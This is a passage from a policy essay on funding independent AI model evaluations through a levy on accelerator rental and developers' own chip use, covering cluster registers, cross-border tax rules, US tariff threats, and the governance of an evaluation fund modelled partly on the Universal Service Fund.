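However, much of the money would come from the wrong companies. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. If new chips went to the same users in the same proportions, more than three-fifths of the charge would fall on other users. Nvidia can't exempt small users, because it doesn't know who will rent the chips from its customers. The charge would also not apply to chips that companies already have.

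### A register of large clusters

A register of large clusters would raise no money itself, but it would help the tax authority check developers' use of their own clusters. The owner of each large cluster would report where it is, who operates it, how many chips of each type it contains and who mainly uses them.

Public information is too vague to base a levy on. Epoch AI's upper estimate of DeepMind's computing, for example, is two and a half times its lower one. An authority could check what owners report against their power use. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 0.9 million per gigawatt. If an owner registered only 400,000 H100-equivalents of similar chips at a site using one gigawatt, an inspector would have good reason to visit.

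The register would need a lower minimum cluster size than the 2023 executive order, which set its minimum at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Renting 20,000 H100s for a year would cost about $480 million at October's price, almost enough to reach the levy's threshold. A minimum of 10,000 would cover most developers that split their computing among several sites. The register should have the same legal protection as tax returns.

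Congress has considered related forms of reporting. The *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill published on GovInfo, includes legal definitions of a data center and its operator that a register could borrow. Senator Mark Warner's proposals of July 2026 combine a new tax with disclosure and enforcement rules, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

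| Remedy | Covers chips already in use? | Who hands over the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on deemed receipts | Yes | The company using its own chips | Officials must set lifetimes and a markup |
| Charge on chip sales | No | Chipmaker or importer | Falls on many small and unrelated users |
| Register of clusters | Yes | Nobody | Raises no money without one of the others |

The best combination is a levy on deemed receipts, supported by a register. A chip charge would be easier to run, but adopting one would mean giving up the idea that the largest developers should pay for the tests.

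### Whether this is still a cloud levy

If the levy also covers developers' use of their own chips, it becomes a levy on the large-scale use of accelerators. Cloud providers would still collect it from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google would collect it from Anthropic and also pay it on DeepMind's computing, while Meta and SpaceX would pay it directly on the chips they own and use. By Epoch AI's estimates, collection through cloud providers and direct payment would each cover about half of the five developers' computing. If including own use also doubled the levy's base in dollars, half the rate would raise the same amount.

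Most of the reasons for collecting through a cloud provider don't apply to developers that own their clusters. They receive no bill, no outside company meters their use, and no provider can cut them off. The tax authority would have to rely on yearly returns, suppliers' accounts and the register.

This also weakens the case for making providers collect the levy from anyone. Once the authority has to assess Google, Meta and SpaceX directly, it could assess OpenAI and Anthropic the same way and use the providers' reports only as a check. Collecting through cloud bills would then be convenient, but the scheme would not depend on it.

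A legislature could reasonably start by levying only rented computing, because the invoices already exist and officials would need time to settle the formula for developers' use of their own clusters. The same law should set the date when the levy extends to that use. If lawmakers put off setting the date, Google and Meta would have a strong reason to lobby against the extension, and the developers that rent would go on paying for everyone's tests.

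## Foreign clouds and the place of supply

An American developer can rent chips in any country with enough power and a good network connection, and several governments could then try to charge the levy. Tax law deals with such conflicts through place-of-supply rules, which assign each sale of a service to one country. A levy on accelerator rental could follow any of three places:

- where the chips stand
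- where the customer is established, meaning where the company that rents the chips has its head office or the branch that uses them
- where the finished model is sold, meaning where the developer's own customers are

### One rental under three rules

Suppose an American developer rents $1 billion of accelerators a year in Norway from a provider owned by a Gulf investment fund, and rents nothing else. The developer uses them to run a model with worldwide sales of $3 billion, including $600 million in Germany. The levy is 0.1 percent of rental spending above $500 million, whichever country charges it.

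If the levy is owed where the chips are, Norway receives $500,000. The provider has buildings and machines there, so Norwegian officials can make it collect the money, no matter who owns the company. But the developer could avoid the levy by renting chips in Sweden instead.

If the levy follows the customer, the United States receives the $500,000, and renting in Sweden makes no difference. But the provider may have no office, bank account or other customers in the United States, so American officials would have little power to make it collect the levy.

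If the levy is charged where the sale takes place, Germany collects it, but German users pay for access to a model, not for chips. Germany would have to decide how much of the Norwegian rental to count as German. Since Germans account for a fifth of the developer's sales, Germany could claim a fifth of the $500 million above the threshold, which would yield $100,000. If it instead applied the threshold only to the German share of the rental, which is $200 million, it would collect nothing. Germany could avoid this calculation by taxing the $600 million of sales directly, but a tax on revenue would not cover unreleased models.

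*Position* favors levying its token tax in the place of use, because a company can move its computing to a low-tax country but can't move its users, and because countries without their own AI developers would also receive some of the money. This is a fair point about who should benefit from AI, but for an evaluation fund, being able to find the payer matters more than dividing the money fairly between countries.

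Conflicts arise when countries choose different rules. If Norway applied its levy based on where the chips are, the United States based on where the customer is, and Germany based on where the sale takes place, the developer would owe $1.1 million on one rental. If Norway instead used the customer's location, the United States used the chips' location, and Germany had no levy, the developer would owe nothing.

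The customer's location is the best place of supply for this levy. European VAT uses it for most services that one business sells to another, and a developer would gain nothing by moving its chips. A French developer renting chips in Texas would owe the United States nothing, but France could charge it.

A developer might have an Irish subsidiary sign the contract. VAT depends on which branch actually uses the service, but that is hard to decide when staff in several countries are building a model. Since the threshold already combines companies under common control, the levy could treat the whole group as established where its parent is. US tax law has a precedent for parents that move abroad on paper, since it generally still treats such a company as American if its former shareholders keep at least 80 percent of it. The group rule could also cover chips that an American group owns in Norway,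 which Wyden's white paper leaves open for its own tax.

### Collecting when the provider is abroad

Tax systems have several ways to tax a service that a customer buys from a foreign seller.

American states with a sales tax also have a use tax. When a resident buys something from an out-of-state seller that didn't charge sales tax, the resident owes the same amount directly to the state. Households mostly ignore this, but auditors can check businesses' books.

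Countries with a VAT use the reverse charge, which makes the buyer declare the tax instead of the seller. If a German company buys €1 million of cloud computing from an American provider, the provider leaves VAT off the invoice and the German company declares the 19 percent tax, or €190,000. If all its own sales carry VAT, it deducts the same amount on the same return, so it gains nothing by hiding the purchase. A levy would have no such deduction, so the developer in Norway could save $500,000 by hiding its rental, although it would also lose an income tax deduction worth far more.

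Under seller registration, the foreign seller charges the tax and pays it to the buyer's government. The European Union requires this of foreign companies that sell digital services to its consumers, and one registration covers all 27 member countries. Seller registration suits a service with millions of buyers who would never file a return. However, a government can put pressure on a foreign seller only if the seller has assets or business in its country, and courts in many countries won't enforce a foreign tax bill unless a treaty obliges them to.

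Under withholding, the buyer keeps part of the price and sends it to the tax office on the seller's behalf. From 2016 to 2025, for example, Indian businesses had to withhold 6 percent of what they paid foreign companies for online advertising. Withholding is useful when the seller owes the tax, but the customer owes this levy, so there is no reason to deduct it from the provider's price.

| Tool | Who hands over the money | Whose cooperation it needs | Use for a levy on foreign rental |
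|---|---|---|---|
| Use tax | Customer | Customer | Good, because the customers are few and large |
| Reverse charge | Customer | Customer | Good where VAT returns already exist |
| Seller registration | Foreign provider | Provider, and perhaps courts in its country | Good only if the provider also does business in the taxing country |
| Withholding | Customer, out of the seller's price | Customer | None, because the seller owes nothing |

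For a handful of developers, the use tax and the reverse charge work the same way, with the developer reporting its foreign rental and paying the levy itself. Federal law already taxes foreign insurance like this. When an American company insures a warehouse with a foreign insurer, the company normally sends in an excise of 4 percent of the premium, unless a treaty waives it. About 170 countries have a VAT, according to Bloomberg Government, so most of the world could add a line for the levy to a return that businesses already file.

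The weakness is that no provider's report confirms the developer's figures. A foreign cloud that also sells in the United States could report voluntarily or as a condition of doing business there. The US government could make reporting a condition of exporting advanced chips to other foreign clouds, much as the Remote Access Security Act would let it require licenses for some foreign users.

### How strong the incentive to move would be

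If the levy applies where the chips are located, a developer can avoid it by choosing a site in another country. Ignoring the threshold, the owner of the $13 billion site from the earlier example, with deemed receipts of $3.36 billion a year, would pay $3.4 million a year at 0.1 percent and $34 million at 1 percent. The table compares these sums with other differences between countries, assuming that the site draws 300 megawatts.

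| Advantage of the other country | Value to the owner | Equivalent at 0.1 percent | Equivalent at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity cheaper by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $26 million a year | 7.8 times the yearly levy | 0.8 times the yearly levy |
| No 6 percent sales tax on the servers | $540 million, once per set of servers | 161 years of levy | 16 years of levy |
| Opening one month earlier | $87 million, once | 26 years of levy | 2.6 years of levy |

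A levy of 0.1 percent costs the owner as much as a rise of 0.13 cents per kilowatt-hour in the price of electricity. Prices differ by far more than that even within the United States, where industrial customers in California pay over 10 cents more than those in Texas. A 1 percent levy is equivalent to a rise of 1.3 cents, which could decide between two otherwise similar sites.

The $540 million is the sales tax on $9 billion of servers. A developer in Virginia is already exempt from it, so it would save no sales tax by leaving. A developer in a state without an exemption could save the money by moving to Virginia instead of abroad.

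The $87 million for a month's delay is the interest on $13 billion at 8 percent a year, assuming the owner has bought everything but can't switch it on. On this estimate, a 0.1 percent levy for a year costs about as much as 28 hours of delay.

Some evidence suggests that delay affects where companies build. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that Google had planned a large project in Finland because getting permits in the United States seemed too difficult, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). That is Trump's account of Google's reasons, but local resistance in the United States is strong. American voters favored limits on development in 52 of the 53 data-center measures on ballots through November 2026, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in Bragg's *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*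 (2026).

Moving abroad doesn't guarantee a faster start. The developer Zerra DC has proposed a data center in rural Queensland with Anthropic as its main long-term tenant. Only two of almost 600 public submissions on the plan expressed outright support, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026).

**Chip access.** The United States controls exports of the most advanced chips, so a low-tax country is of little use to a developer if cloud providers there can't import them. At the speeds assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about eight weeks on 50,000 H100s and less than three on the same number of B200s. Few developers would wait an extra five weeks to avoid a levy of $220,000, or even the $2.2 million they would owe at 1 percent.

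All these comparisons are for new buildings. A customer that rents by the month can move much more easily, especially if the same provider has free machines in both countries. At the late-November price of $9.52 an hour for a B200, a 0.1 percent levy adds about one cent an hour and a 1 percent levy almost ten. An extra cent would be hard to notice among ordinary price differences between clouds, but ten cents might move some flexible work, such as generating training data, which can run far from users.

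### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

The US government may itself make it expensive for American companies to use chips abroad. According to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026), Trump told reporters on November 20, 2026, that companies could build data centers in other countries, but that he would put "a tremendous tax" on them if they did. He then spoke of not allowing it at all, because China would "take all of them". He said he hadn't yet told his officials, and he gave no rate, starting date or list of companies.

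Only Congress can impose a federal tax. According to Bragg, Trump didn't say whether he would ask Congress for one or try to penalize companies with the powers he has. Trump singled out Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland, including in three data centers. No bill, order or further detail appears to have followed by early December.

Information Age points out that Trump didn't say whether the tax would cover sites that American companies only lease. This matters for the developer in Norway, which builds nothing and rents from a foreign owner. A levy tied to the customer would cover that developer even though a tax on construction would not. The two charges also have opposite aims. Trump's tax would succeed if companies stopped building abroad, though it would then raise no money, whereas an evaluation levy raises money only if the activity it charges for continues.

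Companies have reasons to build abroad that a tax wouldn't remove. Ina Fried, a journalist at Axios, notes that they often need foreign sites for reliability, for quick responses, and to comply with laws that require them to process data in a particular country. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, argued that keeping all the infrastructure in the United States would leave it vulnerable.

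Trump also wants to make building at home easier. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that he praised a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. The Senate had approved it the day before his announcement. If the bill becomes law and works, it should do more to keep data centers in the United States than exempting them from a 0.1 percent levy would.

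### Retaliation against digital services taxes

Other governments have to consider how the United States would react to a levy that fell mainly on American companies. The closest precedent is the digital services tax, which takes a percentage of the revenue the largest technology companies earn from users in a country, even if the companies report little profit there. France has charged 3 percent since 2019. More than a dozen countries have such taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

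On June 26, 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the threat came a day after the European Union ratified a trade deal with the United States, and that Brussels didn't back down. Earlier that month, Trump had threatened the same rate on French wine. He appears not to have imposed the 100 percent tariff.

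Trump might not be able to impose it as quickly as he suggested. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had based on emergency powers. He could instead use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, but that requires an investigation into whether a foreign practice burdens American commerce. He announced such an investigation of the European Union in July, after it fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms (冯, 2026). An expert quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* warns that the resulting tariffs may hit European exporters that have nothing to do with technology.

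A low rate offers little protection from US tariffs. Britain's digital services tax is only 2 percent, but the June threat covers it too, as Ingham explains in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (2026). Germany would collect $100,000 from the developer in the example, but it sells well over $100 billion of goods a year to the United States, so even a small chance of a 100 percent tariff would outweigh the revenue.

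A foreign government could argue that an evaluation levy is different because it pays for safety tests and applies to all large users of accelerators, whatever their nationality. But with a threshold of $500 million, nearly all the payers would be American. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation suggests in Bloomberg Government that countries extend their existing VAT to digital services not yet covered, instead of creating an AI excise. This would be harder to call discriminatory, since VAT applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike. But business customers mostly deduct VAT, so it would raise little from developers, and the money would normally go into the general budget.

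### Australia's proposed 5 percent levy

In October 2026 the Australian senator David Pocock called for a 5 percent levy on AI data centers. According to The Point, a news site run by the Australia Institute think tank, he expects it to raise A$500 million, which he compares with what the country spends each year on new social and affordable housing through a national fund. The levy is meant to give Australians a share of the gains from data centers, not to fund AI evaluation.

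Raising A$500 million a year at 5 percent requires an annual base of A$10 billion. At 0.1 percent, the same base would raise A$10 million, or about US$6.6 million, which is less than METR spent in 2024. A medium-sized country that taxes only the chips within its borders can therefore fund one small evaluation group at a barely noticeable rate.

At 5 percent, the levy could drive data centers away. If it applied to deemed receipts, the owner of the $13 billion site would pay $168 million a year, equivalent to adding 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour to its electricity price. The Australian government wants to attract these sites. It has promised standards that would make larger data centers cover their electricity and infrastructure costs, but its new laws are not expected to apply retrospectively. Senator Jacqui Lambie told Parliament she had heard that technology companies were using the prospect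 of data centers to press for changes to copyright law. Companies could bargain over the levy in the same way.

### Acting alone at a low rate

The United States is in the best position to act alone. All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates of computing use are American, so a US levy based on the customer's home country would reach them wherever they rented chips. A 0.1 percent levy would give none of them much reason to move its headquarters. Congress would need no treaty, and foreign governments could not easily object to a US tax on American companies.

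The levy would miss developers based abroad, such as DeepSeek in China or Mistral in France, even if Americans used their models. American developers would then pay for tests that also made their foreign competitors' customers safer, for instance by producing methods anyone can copy. This would be a small grievance at a levy of 0.1 percent but a serious one at 2 percent.

A country with few developers has worse options. Under the customer rule, it would have almost nobody to charge. If it based the levy on where the chips are, it would risk losing data centers, and if it based the levy on where sales are made, it would risk American tariffs. It might do better to pay evaluators from general taxation, as Britain does, until the United States or a large group of countries adopts a levy.

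### A coalition with matching rates

A coalition could charge a higher rate because developers would have fewer untaxed places to go. A coalition would also be harder to punish. *Position* suggests regional agreements for this reason and cites the European Union's privacy law and AI Act as rules that went ahead despite American opposition.

Members would have to agree on who charges first as well as on equal rates. Suppose the United States and Norway both adopt the levy, and the United States gives developers credit for what they have paid abroad. Norway then collects $500,000 from the developer in the example, and the United States collects nothing. Every country with data centers would have a reason to copy Norway. A better rule would give the customer's country the first claim and let the country where the chips are located charge only if the customer's country has no levy. The United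 States would then receive the $500,000 unless it stayed out, in which case Norway would receive it.

This would give the United States a financial reason to join, but the sum is small, and the United States could threaten tariffs instead. The global minimum tax on corporate profits, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, relies on a similar rule that lets other countries collect tax that a company's home country does not. The United States later obtained broad exemptions for its multinationals.

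The European Union is the most obvious core for a coalition, and its leaders are already discussing a tax on some of the same companies. After a summit on November 26, 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that an EU-wide digital services tax had "broad support" as a source of money for the bloc's next long-term budget, according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). The summit ended without a deal, and the next day Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) discussed how the talks could continue.

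New EU taxes generally require every member's consent, so one country that hosts many data centers could block a levy. A smaller group can go ahead without the others, but eleven members that got permission in 2013 to introduce a common tax on financial transactions still had not done so more than a decade later. Countries outside a coalition would also gain more from staying out as the rate rose. At 2 percent, a holdout could offer the $13 billion site a saving of $67 million a year, which would pay for a good deal of new power supply.

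## From the levy to the evaluators

The levy is meant to stop developers from choosing and paying their own testers. Suppose a developer hires an evaluator for $3 million to find out whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. The developer can choose the firm it found easiest to deal with last time. It can hold back the last $1 million until the evaluator softens a harsh paragraph. If it still dislikes the report, it can cut the fee to $2 million next year or hire a different evaluator. Many developers would do none of this, but an evaluator that needs the contract has to consider that they might.

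Under the levy, the developer in the earlier example owes $700,000 a year whatever the evaluators conclude. The fund chooses the evaluator, agrees on a price and pays for the finished work. A developer that refused to pay would be in trouble with the tax authority, and the fund would still pay the evaluator.

Collecting the levy through cloud providers adds little to evaluators' independence. A levy that developers paid directly to the tax authority would protect evaluators almost as well, because the protection comes from making the charge compulsory and having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. Collecting through cloud bills mainly makes the payments regular. The fund would also need a rule, like the AI Evaluator Forum's, that bars evaluators from having other significant business with the developers they test.

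### How influence could return

An evaluator that no longer depends on a developer depends on the fund instead, so developers would have a reason to influence the fund.

The most direct way for industry to influence the body that awards evaluation contracts is through its board. If developers and cloud providers held four of nine seats, they would need only one more vote to keep a strict evaluator from getting contracts. They know the technology well and could advise the board, but they shouldn't vote. This includes cloud providers, since some own shares in developers. A board without industry members could still be partial if a government appointed people who wanted to protect a favored company. Fixed terms that end in different years, multi-year contracts and published reasons for each award would make this harder.

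A single fund also concentrates power. METR now gets almost all its money from donations, and a donor who dislikes its work can't stop others from giving. If donors withdrew because the levy was funding evaluators, an evaluator that offended the fund's board would have no other source of money. Evaluators should therefore be free to accept money from foundations, and the fund should support several evaluators.

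Legislators could apply pressure through the yearly budget. Congress can put the proceeds of a levy in a separate account and still require a vote each year before anyone spends them. After an embarrassing report, it could release only $40 million of the $100 million collected, while developers kept paying the full amount. A law that lets the fund spend its income without a yearly vote avoids this, although a later Congress could change the law.

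Finally, the fund's income would grow with the industry it examines, so its managers would have a financial interest in that growth. The interest would be weak in any single case. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a report that stopped a $200 million training run would cost the fund $200,000, or 0.2 percent of a $100 million income. But managers who hoped to triple their staff might be slow to recommend limits on the whole industry. The law could remove this interest by fixing the fund's budget and adjusting the rate to raise that amount.

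### Keeping the money for evaluation

Faivre and Cen argue that taxes suit AI oversight because new laws assume a capacity for monitoring and auditing that nobody has reliably funded. Companies can pay for their own compliance, but no single company will pay for the shared parts, such as common standards, evaluation tools and a system for reporting incidents. Yearly appropriations can change with political priorities. Faivre and Cen cite as a precedent the fees that tobacco companies pay toward their regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration.

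They also warn that the money may go elsewhere unless the law earmarks it, or reserves it for one purpose. Without earmarking, a legislature could collect $100 million from AI developers, give evaluators $10 million and spend the rest on roads.

Even earmarked money can partly replace existing funding. If Congress gave CAISI $100 million from the levy and stopped its current appropriation of about $10 million, testing would gain only about $90 million. Lawmakers could require the old funding to continue, but they can't easily bind future budgets.

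As Faivre and Cen acknowledge, earmarking also prevents the government from moving the money when needs change. If good evaluators could use only $60 million in a year, the fund would have $40 million left over, and its managers would be tempted to spend it on poor work. They could instead use the surplus to lower the next year's levy rate.

### The Universal Service Fund

The closest working model is the Universal Service Fund, which pays for phone and internet service in places where companies earn too little to provide it. Congress established the fund in its present form in 1996. It supports rural networks, poor households, schools, libraries and rural health care. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, oversees the fund. A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), bills the companies and distributes the money.

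The FCC sets the rate every three months by dividing the fund's expected costs by the revenue that telecom companies expect from interstate and international services. If the costs are a quarter of that revenue, a company that expects $100 million from these services must contribute $25 million. Companies usually pass this on to customers as a separate charge on the bill. The charge can't exceed the official rate, according to tlp.law's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026). At 38.8 percent, a customer with $10 of interstate charges pays at most $3.88 extra.

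The law places this charge on the telecom company, whereas the AI levy would be placed on the customer. Telecom companies receive many of the fund's subsidies, and their trade associations defended it in court. Cloud providers would get nothing from an evaluation fund, so they would have less reason to defend it.

The fund's main difficulty is its rate, which was once under 4 percent and is set to reach 48.3 percent in the first quarter of 2027, the third record in a row (Neenan 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*). USAC's *Contribution Factors* gives the rates for most of 2026.

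| Quarter | Rate | Most a company can add to $10 of interstate charges |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022 | 25.2 percent | $2.52 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 38.1 percent | $3.81 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 37.0 percent | $3.70 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 38.8 percent | $3.88 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 42.0 percent | $4.20 |
| First quarter of 2027 (proposed) | 48.3 percent | $4.83 |

The long rise in the rate happened mainly because people replaced long-distance calls with internet services, which the charge doesn't cover, so it applied to less revenue. Higher spending explains little of the rise. According to the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the fund charged companies $7.4 billion in 1999, adjusted for inflation, and $8.4 billion in 2024. Raising $2 billion in a quarter takes $50 billion of revenue at a rate of 4 percent, but only $4.1 billion at 48.3 percent.

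An evaluation fund with a fixed budget would face the same risk. If OpenAI and Anthropic moved to their own chips and the levy base shrank as much as the telecom base did, a rate of 0.1 percent would have to rise to about 1.2 percent. Each increase would give the remaining renters a stronger reason to buy chips, unless the levy also covered companies' use of their own chips.

With a fixed rate, the fund's income would fall whenever the levy base shrank. A reasonable compromise is to fix the budget for several years and adjust the rate each year to meet it, up to a maximum rate. With a budget of $100 million and a maximum of 0.3 percent, the levy would raise the full budget unless the base fell below about $33 billion.

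### Making cloud companies pay for broadband

Some people want to rescue the Universal Service Fund by charging the companies that now use the networks most. Keith (2026) reports in *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook* that former FCC officials and broadband advocates see hyperscalers and cloud providers as possible contributors. Ramzanali's list of AI taxes also includes expanding the fund.

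Congress has been slow to act. A bipartisan group of lawmakers has worked on a reform since 2025. *Americans could face $100 hike in internet bills under plan eyed by lawmakers* (Miller, November 2026) described an unfiled draft that would charge homes and businesses that have broadband, raise the charge on cell phone lines, and set no limit on the fund's spending. Senator Deb Fischer, one of the group's leaders, dismissed the report as gossip. The draft could still change, and Miller's account doesn't mention a charge on cloud companies.

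If Congress did charge cloud companies for broadband, the evaluation levy would compete with a much larger charge for the same money. The Universal Service Fund needs about $8 billion a year, 80 times as much as a $100 million evaluation fund. Raising a quarter of that from $100 billion of accelerator rental would require a 2 percent charge, compared with 0.1 percent for evaluation. Cloud providers could collect both charges through the same billing system, but the proceeds should go into separate funds. In a shared fund, evaluators would compete every year with schools and rural hospitals, which have many more supporters in Congress.

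### A tax or a regulatory fee

American law distinguishes taxes from fees, mainly by who benefits. Under a 1974 Supreme Court definition, a fee pays for a benefit to the payer that the rest of society doesn't share, while a tax pays for something that benefits the public. If a developer ordered a government test so it could sell its model to banks, the charge for that test would be a fee. The evaluation levy looks more like a tax, because the whole public benefits from learning that a model could help someone build a weapon. Some payers would also have no model to test, such as companies that only run other developers' models.

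The levy is arguably a fee, because developers create the need for the tests. American banks pay for their own supervision in a similar way. The Court considered such charges in 2025 and found them hard to classify because bank supervision benefits both the banks and the public.

Whether a charge counts as a tax or a fee can determine who may impose it. In the 1974 case, the Court refused to let the FCC charge cable television companies for the whole cost of regulating them, because some of that work benefited the public. The Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, likewise couldn't create an evaluation levy under a general power to charge for its services, so Congress would have to authorize one. In California, a tax needs two-thirds of each house of the legislature, but a simple majority can approve a fee that covers the reasonable cost of regulation. The European Union could adopt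 its yearly fee for supervising the largest online platforms without the unanimous consent that a new EU tax generally requires.

US agencies generally have to hand the money they collect, including fees, to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it. Whether or not the levy is called a fee, the law would have to create a fund for it, state what the fund may pay for and authorize the spending.

Congress could leave the exact rate to an agency. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that contributions to the Universal Service Fund were taxes and that Congress must therefore set a rate or a maximum itself. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It held that, for taxes and fees alike, Congress must make clear what policy the agency should pursue and where its power ends.

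The Court upheld the universal service law because it requires the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the Court read as both a minimum and a maximum. The opinion explains that someone who asks a friend to order sufficient food for five people does not want 500 boxes of pizza. The law also defines who may receive the subsidies and for what kind of service. A levy to raise "enough money for AI safety" would be easier to challenge, since almost any research could qualify. A law that listed the kinds of model and danger to be tested and the conditions an evaluator must meet would be harder to challenge. A maximum rate would also give the three dissenting judges the numerical limit they wanted.

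### Who may run the fund

In October 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit found a different fault in the Universal Service Fund. In *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (Clement, 2026), it held that the FCC had no authority to create USAC, because federal law forbids agencies to set up corporations to act for them unless Congress has specifically allowed it. The court therefore struck down the 38.1 percent rate for the last quarter of 2025, which the FCC had based on USAC's figures.

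Companies still have to contribute. But Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, see no reason why the same argument wouldn't work against later rates, which Consumers' Research has already challenged. Neenan reports that consumer advocacy groups plan to contest the ruling. Congress could protect an evaluation fund from this problem with one sentence that creates the body in charge or authorizes an agency to create it.

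Independence from the government is harder to arrange. According to POTs and PANs' *Courts Invalidate USAC* (2026), the FCC chose a neutral non-profit to protect the fund from politics. But the FCC fully controls USAC. It appoints the board, approves the budget and makes the final decision on the rate, so USAC only gives advice. The Supreme Court accepted USAC's role in 2025 because of this control. In July 2026 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, announced a full review of USAC, promising lower costs and more accountability from its board. Bode (2026), in *Trump Republicans Are Destroying Decades Of Policy Progress On Affordable Broadband*, regards the review as part of an attack on affordable internet access. Whether or not Bode is right, a non-profit under an agency's control can't keep politics out of the fund.

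An evaluation fund could divide the work between a government agency and the fund's own board. The agency would set the levy rate, because a private body that decided what companies owe would be using public power. The board would choose the evaluators, under conditions written in the law. The agency could audit the board's spending but could not cancel an evaluator's contract because it disliked the results.

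The Constitution limits how far Congress can protect the members of such a board from removal. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to oversee auditors and funded it with a compulsory charge on listed companies. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down its members' protection from removal because the President couldn't freely remove them or the officials who supervised them. An evaluation board with the same two layers of protection would probably face the same objection.

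Appeals should also be limited to whether the evaluators followed the rules. Anyone who objects to a decision by USAC can ask the FCC to review it from scratch. If a developer could do the same with an unwelcome test result, it would only need to persuade a political appointee, not an evaluator. A developer that disputes the findings should instead publish its reply alongside the report.
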